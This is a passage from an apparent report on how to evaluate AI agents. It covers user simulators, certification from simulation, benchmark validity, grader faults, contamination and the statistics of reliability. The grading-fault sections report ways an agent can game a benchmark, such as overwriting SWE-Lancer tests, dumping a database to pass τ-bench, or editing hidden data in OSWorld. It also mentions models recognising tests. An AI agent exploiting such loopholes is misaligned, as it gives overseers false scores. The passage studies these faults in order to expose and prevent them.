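An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, and the success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who tried several simulated users and published the best result could report a score almost nine points higher without improving the agent.

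A simulator that lowers an agent's scores is not necessarily more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a team that trained user models on real conversations and found that assistants then performed substantially worse. The survey interprets this as a sign that cooperative simulators had been hiding the assistants' weaknesses. But when Zhou and colleagues tried four models specialised for imitating people, the agent's success rate fell below its rate with human users, which they attribute to the models' poor grasp of the role they had to play.

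Their study casts doubt on the scoring too. Participants judged the interaction a success in 70.6% of the cases that the software had marked as failures, and judged it a failure or only partly successful in a third of the cases marked as successes. People aren't a perfect standard, because a customer can't see the database and may believe the agent issued a refund when it didn't.

Simulations are more reliable for comparing agents than for measuring their absolute success rates. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working with people, used simulated users to measure how much human participation helps. When other models played the user, the share of tasks completed still rose by an average of 19.4 points over the agent working alone. All of these users were AI models, so real people might help less. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*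 (2026), researchers trained assistants with different simulated users, then tested each one with simulators it had not met in training. The differences between the assistants matched those in a study with human participants. So if version 3.2 of the purchasing agent beats version 3.1 with several unrelated simulated employees, it is probably better, but its exact success rate with real employees remains unknown.

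### A certificate based on simulation

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, the source of the operational envelope, proposes certifying agents from simulation. Software reads a structured description of an industry's rules, called an ontology, and generates test scenarios from it. For each rule, it generates at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which the agent should catch a violation. For a numerical limit, it also generates cases just below and just above the limit, which for the purchasing agent would be orders of $4,999 and $5,001. An AI model judges each response. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is approved for deployment, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a human operator's consent, and one that passes fewer is blocked. The resulting Trust Certificate expires after a set time, or as soon as the code,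 the model or the ontology changes.

Several of these terms are sensible, and the expiry rule resembles the one in the purchasing claim, but the evidence is much weaker than the design. The pilot study in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* compared four ways of writing scenarios, using 1,800 scenarios and a checklist of 125 legal requirements. Scenarios from the ontology covered 48.3% of the checklist. The usual method, which crosses invented personas with types of situation, covered 33.1%. A plain prompt covered about 41%, which the study could not distinguish from the ontology's result. The certificate requires 95% coverage, but an agent could have passed every scenario from the best method and been tested on only about half of the requirements.

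The study also planted 25 faults in agents, such as a wrong reporting threshold. The ontology's scenarios exposed 40% of them when run, the lowest figure of the four methods. When two other models wrote the scenarios, the figure was 51% for one and 56% for the other.

The paper discloses most of its assumptions. The pass marks are illustrative, and nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. No agent in the pilot reached 95%. The software that would run the simulations and block failing agents is a proposed design. The same model wrote the scenarios and served as judge in the main experiment, and one person designed both the ontology and the checklist. The lead author also founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.

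The largest assumption is that passing the tests predicts good behaviour in use. The pilot compared sets of tests and did not follow approved and rejected agents into service to see which caused more trouble. The paper gives one anecdote from practice, in which an agent screening new customers at a Vietnamese bank missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting had stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. It credits the simulation gate with finding the fault but later describes the gate as only proposed. Few people doubt that simulation can catch mistakes, and finding one fault is evidence only for that claim.

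A pass rate is also the wrong measure for a fitness claim, because the scenarios test each rule in a rulebook with its own cases rather than reflecting the mix of orders that employees actually send. Commercial certification already uses simulated attacks, so buyers will face the same problem there.

### Where simulation is the better evidence

Testers should still use simulation before moving to real work, because some events are too rare or too harmful to wait for. Suppose a fraudster writes to the purchasing agent, posing as a known supplier with new bank details. The company may see this a few times a year, so a month-long trial may not include it. In a simulator, testers can stage five hundred versions in an afternoon. With Emergence World's platform, they can also stage phishing, sudden shortages or an agent that turns on the others, and record whether the damage spreads. Nobody could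 responsibly arrange these events in a working company.

Testers can combine the real frequency of fraud attempts with the agent's failure rate in simulation. If the company's records show four attempts a year, and the agent falls for 2% of simulated ones, the expected number of successful frauds is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 a year, or about one every twelve years. This estimate assumes that the simulated fraudsters are as cunning as real ones, but testers can state that assumption and ask a fraud investigator to challenge it.

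Simulation also lets testers compare two versions of the agent on the same order from an identical starting state, or give one version that order a hundred times. In the company, the first order changes the stock, so the second never starts from quite the same state.

Failures in simulation are often more informative than successes. If the agent pays a simulated fraudster, testers need only check whether a real fraudster could send the same message. If so, they have found a fault worth fixing. To rely on a success, they would have to know that the simulator included everything that might have made the agent fail.

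### How a simulator earns credit

Engineers have relied on simulations in dangerous fields for decades, and their standards call for testing the simulator itself. These standards define verification and validation differently from ISO/IEC, whose definitions apply to claims. For a simulator, verification means checking that the software does what its designers intended, and validation means checking that it matches the real world closely enough for its intended use. For example, a simulated purchasing system that applies every discount as specified passes verification, but it fails validation if real suppliers often forget the discount.

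NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations*, NASA-STD-7009, first issued in 2008, calls for analysts to report a result's credibility to decision-makers along with the result. Its credibility scale grades factors separately, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results and the model's history of use. Decision-makers can therefore see when a well-written program has never been compared with reality.

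How much validation a simulation needs depends on the decision it informs. *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' medical device standard known as V&V 40, starts from the model's "context of use", meaning its role in answering a specific question. The risk of relying on the model depends on how much it influences the decision, compared with other evidence, and on how bad a wrong decision would be. A simulation needs little validation if it helps a developer choose between two prompts for the purchasing agent, but a great deal if it is the only basis for letting the agent spend the company's money unsupervised.

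The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) makes a similar demand in its guidelines for validating automated driving systems. Its credibility assessment covers a simulator's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. A simulator that is accurate for dry motorways may be unfit to support a claim about icy streets. Similarly, showing that a purchasing simulator matches routine reorders does not show that it is accurate for emergency purchases. None of these standards was written for agents based on language models, and a simulated person who converses is harder to validate than a simulated brake.

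*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) shows what validating a simulated user might involve. The study uses 442,516 real sessions and 20,100 simulated replays, and separates three questions: whether the simulator ranks agents correctly, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each replay keeps the original user's goals and constraints. A simulator could succeed at one and fail at another. The researchers also deliberately damaged some replays to test whether their measures would detect the damage.

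Fixing one fault in a simulated customer can introduce another. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulated customer's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people. On 50 tasks, some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its predictions of the agent's success got worse. They recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set to evaluate it. They also suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks with people.

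### A prediction for the purchasing agent

A simulator that reproduces old orders may have been tuned to them. A harder test is to write down a prediction about new orders before anyone has seen them. Suppose version 3.2 of the purchasing agent completes 1,984 of 2,000 simulated requests correctly, or 99.2%. If the simulator is faithful, the agent should complete about 992 of the next 1,000 real requests correctly and fail about 8. Chance variation in those 1,000 requests has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and estimating the success rate from only 2,000 simulated requests adds about 2.0. Combined as the square root of the sum of squares, they come to about 3.4. A range of two standard deviations either side of 992 is therefore 985 to 999 correct requests.

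The developer could then give the assessor this statement before the trial starts:

> Version 3.2 of the purchasing agent will correctly complete between 985 and 999 of the first 1,000 real requests of up to $5,000 without help. It will correctly complete at least 95 of the first 100 requests that leave out a quantity, product code or address. Employees will give up on the agent and order another way for no more than five of the 1,000 requests, and these will count as not completed. A buyer will confirm each result with the supplier. The simulator fails this test if any figure falls outside its range. The developer will publish the result either way.

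The second and third predictions test whether the simulator accounts for real employees writing vague requests and losing patience, since simulated users have gone wrong there before. If the gap were as large as the 14 points in τ-bench, the agent would complete about 850 of the 1,000 requests, too few to attribute to chance. Completing all 1,000 would also be evidence against the simulator.

A simulator can accurately predict the performance of an agent that fails. If 987 of the 1,000 orders come out right, the simulator has predicted well, but the agent has missed its 99% target. A sample of 1,000 orders is also too small to measure a harm rate of one in 1,000 reliably, so evidence about rare fraud would still come mostly from staged attacks, and this should be stated in the claim.

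If the prediction fails, the developer can compare the real conversations with the simulated ones to find which assumption was wrong. Perhaps real employees left out product codes far more often than simulated ones did. The developer can then use those 1,000 orders to correct the simulator, but the next prediction has to be about new orders.

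## What a reproducible benchmark has to show

The purchasing simulator imitates one company, so its results are little help to a buyer choosing between several vendors' agents. That buyer needs scores from a shared benchmark. Suppose an association of purchasing managers publishes a benchmark of 400 ordering tasks, and the developer reports that version 3.2 completes 92% of them. The score supports a claim about purchasing only if the tasks require skill at purchasing, the grader passes correct orders and rejects incorrect ones, and the agent has not seen the tasks before. Other people also need the harness and enough of the materials to rerun the benchmark and get about the same score.

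The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice similarly requires companies that develop general-purpose models to show that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. A score has internal validity if it reflects what the agent did rather than a fault in the test. Testers should check this first, because a second laboratory can reproduce a score even when the test is faulty.

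### Whether the tasks require the claimed ability

Many benchmark designers never show that their tasks measure what they are meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword, which left 2,189. An AI model screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what its designers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored them and what they claimed.

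| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Tasks taken wholly or partly from whatever data was at hand | 39.3% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what its designers claim | 46.6% |
| No comparison with a more realistic setting | 68.8% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |

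Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The shares are approximate because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52). The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Using whatever data is at hand can change what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger ones. The purchasing benchmark would have the same fault if the association took its tasks from a training manual where every product code is complete and every supplier has stock.

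An agent can also pass a task without having the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call a task valid if an agent can solve it when, and only when, the agent has that ability. They found that in 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%.

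The purchasing benchmark would also need some forbidden orders, to test whether the agent refuses them. If 60 of the 400 tasks were forbidden orders, an idle agent would score 15%. The association could require the agent to tell the employee which rule the order breaks, and should publish the idle agent's score alongside the other agents' scores.

A difficulty built into a task tests an agent only if the agent encounters it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators, presents 108 long computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The researchers tagged each task with its intended difficulties, such as an email that arrives midway and changes the job. For three models, they then checked the records to see whether the agent had handled each difficulty, failed because of it, or never faced it. An agent that fails at login, or gets its credit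 by editing hidden data directly, gives no evidence about how it would have dealt with the email.

About 90% of these tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field by using tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do often. The tasks may well be realistic, but they aren't a random sample of office work, so an agent that completes 20% of them can't necessarily do 20% of an office's work.

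### Whether the grader passes only correct work

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. They applied it to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven in their grading, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. The table lists some of the grading faults, including faults in CVE-Bench and the original OSWorld.

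| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | Some tasks check only for a piece of text, so an agent can pass by printing the whole database | About 40% without real work, counting the impossible requests |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can replace the tests with one that always passes | 100% without real work |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | 31 points too high |
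| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for a delay command in a log, whether or not the command ran | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and an AI judge accepts empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | Live websites changed, so the grader looked for page elements that had gone | 28 points too low on browser tasks |

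The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are what a useless or dishonest agent could score, and ordinary agents may never have used those loopholes. The KernelBench and OSWorld errors were in scores that researchers had already obtained with real agents. Both kinds of flaw matter for a certificate, since developers have a financial reason to find loopholes and an agent may find one on its own.

The OSWorld error made an agent look worse than it was. OpenAI found similar errors in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems in which an agent has to fix a reported fault and the fix has to pass tests. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently. They found that 59.4% had serious faults in the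 tests or the description, and that in 35.5% the tests required specific details of the code, so many working solutions failed. Other tests checked behavior that the description didn't mention. In OpenAI's example, sympy-18199, the description mentions one bug but the tests also check two others, so an agent can fix the described bug and still fail.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it selected because its model found them hard. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 may contain more. Checking problems that a model fails works well for finding tests that reject correct work, but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong work. Zhu and colleagues cite separate research which found that incorrect fixes could pass the tests for 5.2% of the problems. They report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard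 positions were wrong as a result.

Moving to a newer benchmark didn't solve the problem. OpenAI had encouraged people to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because its models compete on both benchmarks. But the problems are public, so other engineers can check OpenAI's examples.

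### Full and partial completion

Testers also have to decide how to score a task that an agent almost finishes. *OSWorld 2.0* uses an average of 27 checkpoints per task and reports both the share of tasks completed in full and the average partial score. Its agents may take several actions per step in "batched" mode but only one in "single" mode.

| Agent | Completed in full | Partial score | Cost per task |
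|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |

The choice of score changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of both versions of Opus 4.7 on partial score but behind them on full completion. A developer could truthfully advertise a 55% score on professional computer work for an agent that leaves four in five tasks unfinished.

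Large gaps between an agent's partial score and its full completion rate are normal for long tasks. If an agent had a 97% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints, its average partial score would be 97%, but it would complete only 0.97²⁷, or about 44%, of tasks in full. Real checkpoints aren't independent, because one early mistake can spoil many later steps, but small errors still add up.

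Partial scores help developers find where an agent goes wrong, but certifiers should use full completion for unattended work. If the purchasing agent orders the right packing tape in the right quantity at the right price but sends it to the wrong warehouse, it has met three of four conditions, and the warehouse that needs the tape doesn't receive it.

Neither score covers harm outside the task. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent uploaded a software project but left a secret access key in one of the files. *OSWorld 2.0* includes separate safety checks for a subset of tasks to catch such side effects. Zhu and colleagues likewise advise graders to check for unintended changes as well as intended ones. For the purchasing benchmark, that means confirming that the tape is on order and that the agent hasn't cancelled someone else's delivery.

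### Whether the agent has seen the tasks

A benchmark is contaminated if the agent or its developers had access to the tasks or answers before the test. This usually happens through training data, because developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which can include public benchmarks. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, which suggests that some had memorised the originals. OpenAI also found contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Faulty tests can help reveal contamination, because an agent that supplies a detail the tests require but the task description omits may have seen the original fix, although it may also have guessed correctly.

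Answers can also reach the agent through its harness or during the test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents on nine benchmarks and used an AI model to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. They found that a harness in τ-bench's official repository included real test tasks among its worked examples, so they had to discard runs they had already paid for. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the benchmark's answers online.

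Developers can contaminate a benchmark without seeing any answers if they adjust the agent's instructions until its score goes up. To prevent this, the International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. With 400 purchasing tasks, a developer might use 5, 295 and 100. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small benchmarks. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, so only 22 to 32 would be left for the reported score, too few to measure it precisely.

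Keeping tasks private is the most direct protection against contamination, but it prevents outsiders from checking them. Researchers found the faults in τ-bench, SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench because they could read the tasks and the graders. In a private benchmark, a test that rejects correct orders might go unnoticed for years, and a vendor that failed couldn't show that the test was wrong. Privacy is also hard to maintain. Testing a model that runs on its developer's computers means sending the tasks to that developer, so the benchmark's owner needs an agreement that the developer won't keep or train on them.

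The association could combine the two approaches by publishing the grader, the test environment and 300 randomly chosen tasks, and keeping the other 100 private. Outside reviewers would inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and the association would publish those tasks after replacing them. Because the split is random, an agent should score about the same on both sets. If the purchasing agent got 92% on the public tasks and 78% on the private ones, memorisation or excessive tuning would be the likely cause. A certifier should use the private score, because contamination almost always favours the developer.

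### Whether the harness is fixed and published

A developer can change a score without changing the model. Suppose the purchasing agent's 92% came from using its developer's harness, which gives the model a running summary of each order. In a plain harness that the association provides for every vendor, the same model completes only 75% of the tasks.

The 75% is the better figure for comparing models, because the plain harness is the same for every vendor. The 92% is more relevant to a customer who buys the developer's product with its harness. But anyone who compared the 92% with another model's score in the plain harness would mistake the effect of the harness for the effect of the model.

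The set-up affects published results too. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 take several actions per step raised its full-completion rate in *OSWorld 2.0* from 13.9% to 18.2%, though the difference is only about five tasks and could be partly luck. Kapoor and colleagues compared harnesses built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark that tests reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a programming benchmark. On a web benchmark, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI's models with the other, so the choice of harness could decide which company's models ranked first.

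A developer that builds separate harnesses for purchasing, travel booking and expense claims may get a high score in each, but it has tested three agents. To support a claim that one agent has general autonomy, the developer has to use the same harness for all three kinds of task, and it should expect lower scores.

Sometimes a team changes both the harness and the grading. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an experiment on the official release of OSWorld 2.0 in which the agent could use a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard. The same model, qwen3.7-plus, powered the agent, graded the parts that needed an AI judge and simulated the user. In the benchmark designers' own experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this grading and simulated the user. Model-based grading contributes only 11.5% of the total score, but under full-completion scoring a single lenient judgment can turn a failure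 into a success. *LongHorizon-Harness* documents the changes, so readers can see that its scores aren't directly comparable with the official ones.

The purchasing agent's developer should report a score with the harness that customers receive. To compare its model with others, it can also report a score from a common harness and label both scores clearly.

### Whether an outsider can run it again

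A benchmark with published code can still be hard to reproduce if it depends on things that change, such as live websites. In the original OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks stopped working because real websites had changed their layouts, addresses or functions. *OSWorld 2.0* instead supplies its own copies of 31 web services, along with starting files and messages for each task. This makes the benchmark easier to repeat but slightly less realistic, since its email service and bank never change unexpectedly.

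The model can change too. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping the same address for requests. Others serve a compressed version whose answers may differ. A result should therefore record the provider, the exact model version and the date of the test. If the provider later withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the run, but people can still regrade the saved logs.

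Cost also limits who can check a result. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models, or less than $2 a run, but they didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Longer tasks cost much more. One pass through *OSWorld 2.0* with its highest-scoring agent costs about $7,800, and at the same cost per task, 21,730 runs would cost nearly $1.6 million. A certification scheme that relies on independent reruns must decide who pays for them, and a certifier that depends on the developer's money has a conflict of interest.

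When Kapoor and colleagues began, only two of their nine benchmarks had been run with the same harness on four or more of their chosen models. Their common system therefore made many comparisons possible for the first time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date, but lessons from the logs still apply. On three benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed, so flaws in the tests may have caused some of those failures.

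The logs also showed differences in behaviour that the scores did not reflect. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that gives zero for any failure scores this the same as declining to book, although a real customer would not see them as equal. The researchers needed the logs to look for such behaviour. They used an AI model to flag it and checked a sample by hand, so they may have missed cases.

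### What official guidance covers

NIST AI 800-2 is draft guidance from the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on automated benchmarks of language models and agent systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft groups its voluntary practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network still linked to this initial draft, so a developer that says it follows NIST AI 800-2 should specify which version.

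The network wrote its own guidance for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It asks them to:

- define what they want to measure and justify their choice of benchmark;
- read some of the tasks themselves;
- check automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample;
- start with small runs to catch bugs;
- keep complete logs of the agent and of any AI judge, with the model version, provider, code version and settings;
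- read transcripts for signs of cheating or of a model recognising that it is in a test.

But the guidance puts evaluations of agents outside its scope. The network says many of the practices apply to them, but refers readers to other sources, including Zhu and colleagues, for matters such as reliability, harness design and isolating the agent from other systems. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a vendor could follow every instruction and still publish a misleading claim about its agent. Certifiers can use the guidance for record-keeping, but they need the checklist, or something like it, to judge the tasks and the grader.

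### What should come with the score

The developer's "92%" becomes useful to others if it comes with the following materials. The middle column applies each one to the purchasing benchmark, and the right-hand column gives the fault it would help a reader detect.

| Item | Purchasing benchmark | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and limits | Ordering routine supplies within company policy; no price negotiation | A broad claim from a narrow test |
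| Tasks and how the association chose them | 400 tasks drawn at random from members' past orders, 300 of them public | Unusually easy tasks |
| Environment | Copies of the purchasing system and supplier websites, reset after each task | Outdated websites or data left from an earlier task |
| Grader and its error rate | The code, and buyers' own verdicts on 100 graded runs | Correct orders failed or wrong ones passed |
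| Agent and harness | Version 3.2, with its model, provider, instructions, tools, settings and test date | A score from a different agent |
| Baselines | Scores for an idle agent and for experienced buyers | Tasks that need no skill, or that nobody can do |
| Results | Full completion, partial score, harmful orders, cost and statistical error | Unfinished or harmful work behind a good average |
| Contamination record | Separate public and private scores, and a list of tasks used for tuning | Memorised answers or excessive tuning |
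| Logs | Every action and grading decision, including failed and abandoned runs | Shortcuts, cheating and selective reporting |
| Known faults | A dated list of broken tasks and how the developer scored them | Convenient exclusions |

Private tasks and their logs would go to the certifier instead of the public. A second laboratory could run ten public tasks to check its set-up before running the rest. If the developer scored 92% on the public tasks and the laboratory gets 91%, the difference is small enough to be chance. If the laboratory gets 78%, it can compare the two sets of logs task by task to find out whether the agent made different choices, a website copy failed to load, or the grader judged the same order differently.

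## How many runs a reliability claim needs

A score of 92% on the 300 public purchasing tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a second laboratory's score of 91% is within the expected variation. That is precise enough to compare products, but not to test the purchasing claim of at least 99% correct orders and at most one harmful order in 1,000. The number of runs testers need depends on how low a failure rate the developer claims and how much the runs resemble one another.

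### Starting from zero failures

Suppose testers give the agent *n* orders and see no failures. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because an agent that rarely fails will often get through a short test by luck. If each order fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, testers make *n* large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

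(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so testers need 299 clean runs. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*. For example, an agent with 30 clean runs could still be failing one order in ten.

If a failure does occur, the testers need a larger sample to support the same limit.

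| Failures seen | Runs to show a rate below 1% | Runs to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 299 runs, see a failure and extend the test to 473, the agent gets a second chance to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Repeating the whole test causes the same problem. An agent that fails 1% of the time passes a 299-run test about once in 20 attempts, so a developer who kept repeating the test would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The certifier therefore needs a record of every attempt, including abandoned ones.

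### Why repeats count for less

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs on similar tasks aren't. If the agent misreads the currency on one foreign invoice, it will probably misread the next one.

Suppose testers of a general office agent choose 60 task families and do 50 runs in each, for a total of 3,000. Survey statisticians correct for this grouping with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per family and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same family. When failures are rare, a ρ of 0.3 means that if one run in a family fails, any other run in that family has about a 30% chance of failing. The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to only about 191 independent ones. If all 3,000 runs succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6%, compared with 0.1% if the runs were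 independent.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and testers can't check it from a test with no failures, because they need failures to see which ones occur together. The limit would be about 0.6% with a correlation of 0.1, and 4.9% with a correlation of 1, where a whole family succeeds or fails together. Because the correlation is unknown and the correction is only approximate for very rare failures, testers should report the limit for several correlations.

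More runs in the same families add little evidence. If runs within a family have a correlation of 0.3, 60 families provide at most as much evidence as 60/0.3 = 200 independent runs, however many times testers run each one.

| Families × runs in each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 50 | 3,000 | 191 | 1.6% |
| 60 × 1,000 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.5% |
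| 300 × 10 | 3,000 | 811 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 × 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A buyer of a general agent may worry less about its average failure rate than about whether it can't do some kind of work. For that question, each family counts as a single observation. If testers pick 60 families at random and see no failures, up to 4.9% of all families could still contain a failure that 50 runs would have revealed. In a company with 200 kinds of office work, that is nearly ten. Getting the figure below 1% takes 299 families with no failures.

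The strength of the evidence for a general claim depends on how many task families testers tried and whether they picked them at random. Even a million purchase orders placed without an error would be evidence about only one family.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that people often report as one number. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those.

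The difference matters most for the margin of error. Suppose the office agent succeeds in 95% of its 3,000 runs, again with a within-family correlation of 0.3. That figure is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points as an estimate of its success rate on those 60 families, but only to within about 3.1 points for all the families they were drawn from, because another draw of 60 might have been harder. A developer could report the 0.7-point margin with a claim about all the families, and few buyers would notice.

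NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. It also notes that evaluators often calculate a margin by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. This margin is valid for generalised accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but not among AI evaluators. In the simplest version, each family *f* has its own success rate *p*, and the model assumes that

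ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = μ + *u*

where μ is the agent's overall level and *u* is the family's deviation from it, usually drawn from a bell curve. By estimating how widely *u* varies, evaluators learn how much a new family might differ from the ones they tested. Military testers use the same technique. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, it lets them account for differences between test days while still drawing conclusions about other days.

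Keller and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on results from 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. When its assumptions held, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those of simpler methods, with narrower margins of error. It also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin set, the models were more consistent on each question, but their success varied more between questions.

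The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions. If an agent handles 57 families almost perfectly and fails completely in three, a bell curve fits its results badly. The method also doesn't help when a test has no failures, because there is no variation to analyse. It is useful for the purchasing agent's 99% threshold, where some failures are likely, but much less useful for the harm threshold.

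### Two agents with the same average

Inconsistency on the same task affects more than the margin of error. Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time even though one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

An agent with a 90% chance of getting any order right on each attempt will get the same order right eight times in a row only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. A second agent that always gets 90% of orders right and always fails the rest will succeed on all eight attempts for 90% of orders. This measure is called pass^8. Another measure, pass@8, counts a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which gives the first agent almost 100% and the second 90%. Pass^8 is the relevant measure for unattended work, but a developer could report pass@8 to make the erratic agent look better.

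With eight different orders chosen at random, though, both agents have a 43% chance of getting them all right. But the second agent's owner can do more about its failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a targeted remedy is possible when failures fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when they are unpredictable. If the second agent fails only on orders with handwritten attachments, the company can send those to a buyer and leave the rest to the agent. With the first agent, a buyer would have to check every order.

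The two agents also need different tests. Testers learn as much about the first agent from repeating an old task as from trying a new one, but they learn nothing more about the second from repeating a task whose result they have already seen. Since testers don't know in advance which kind of agent they have, a sensible plan covers many tasks and repeats some of them.

### Twelve measures of reliability

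A single success rate can't distinguish these agents or show how much harm their failures do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take four further properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Property | Measure | What testers calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
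| | Action mix | How similar the types of action are across runs |
| | Action order | How similar the sequences of actions are |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are |
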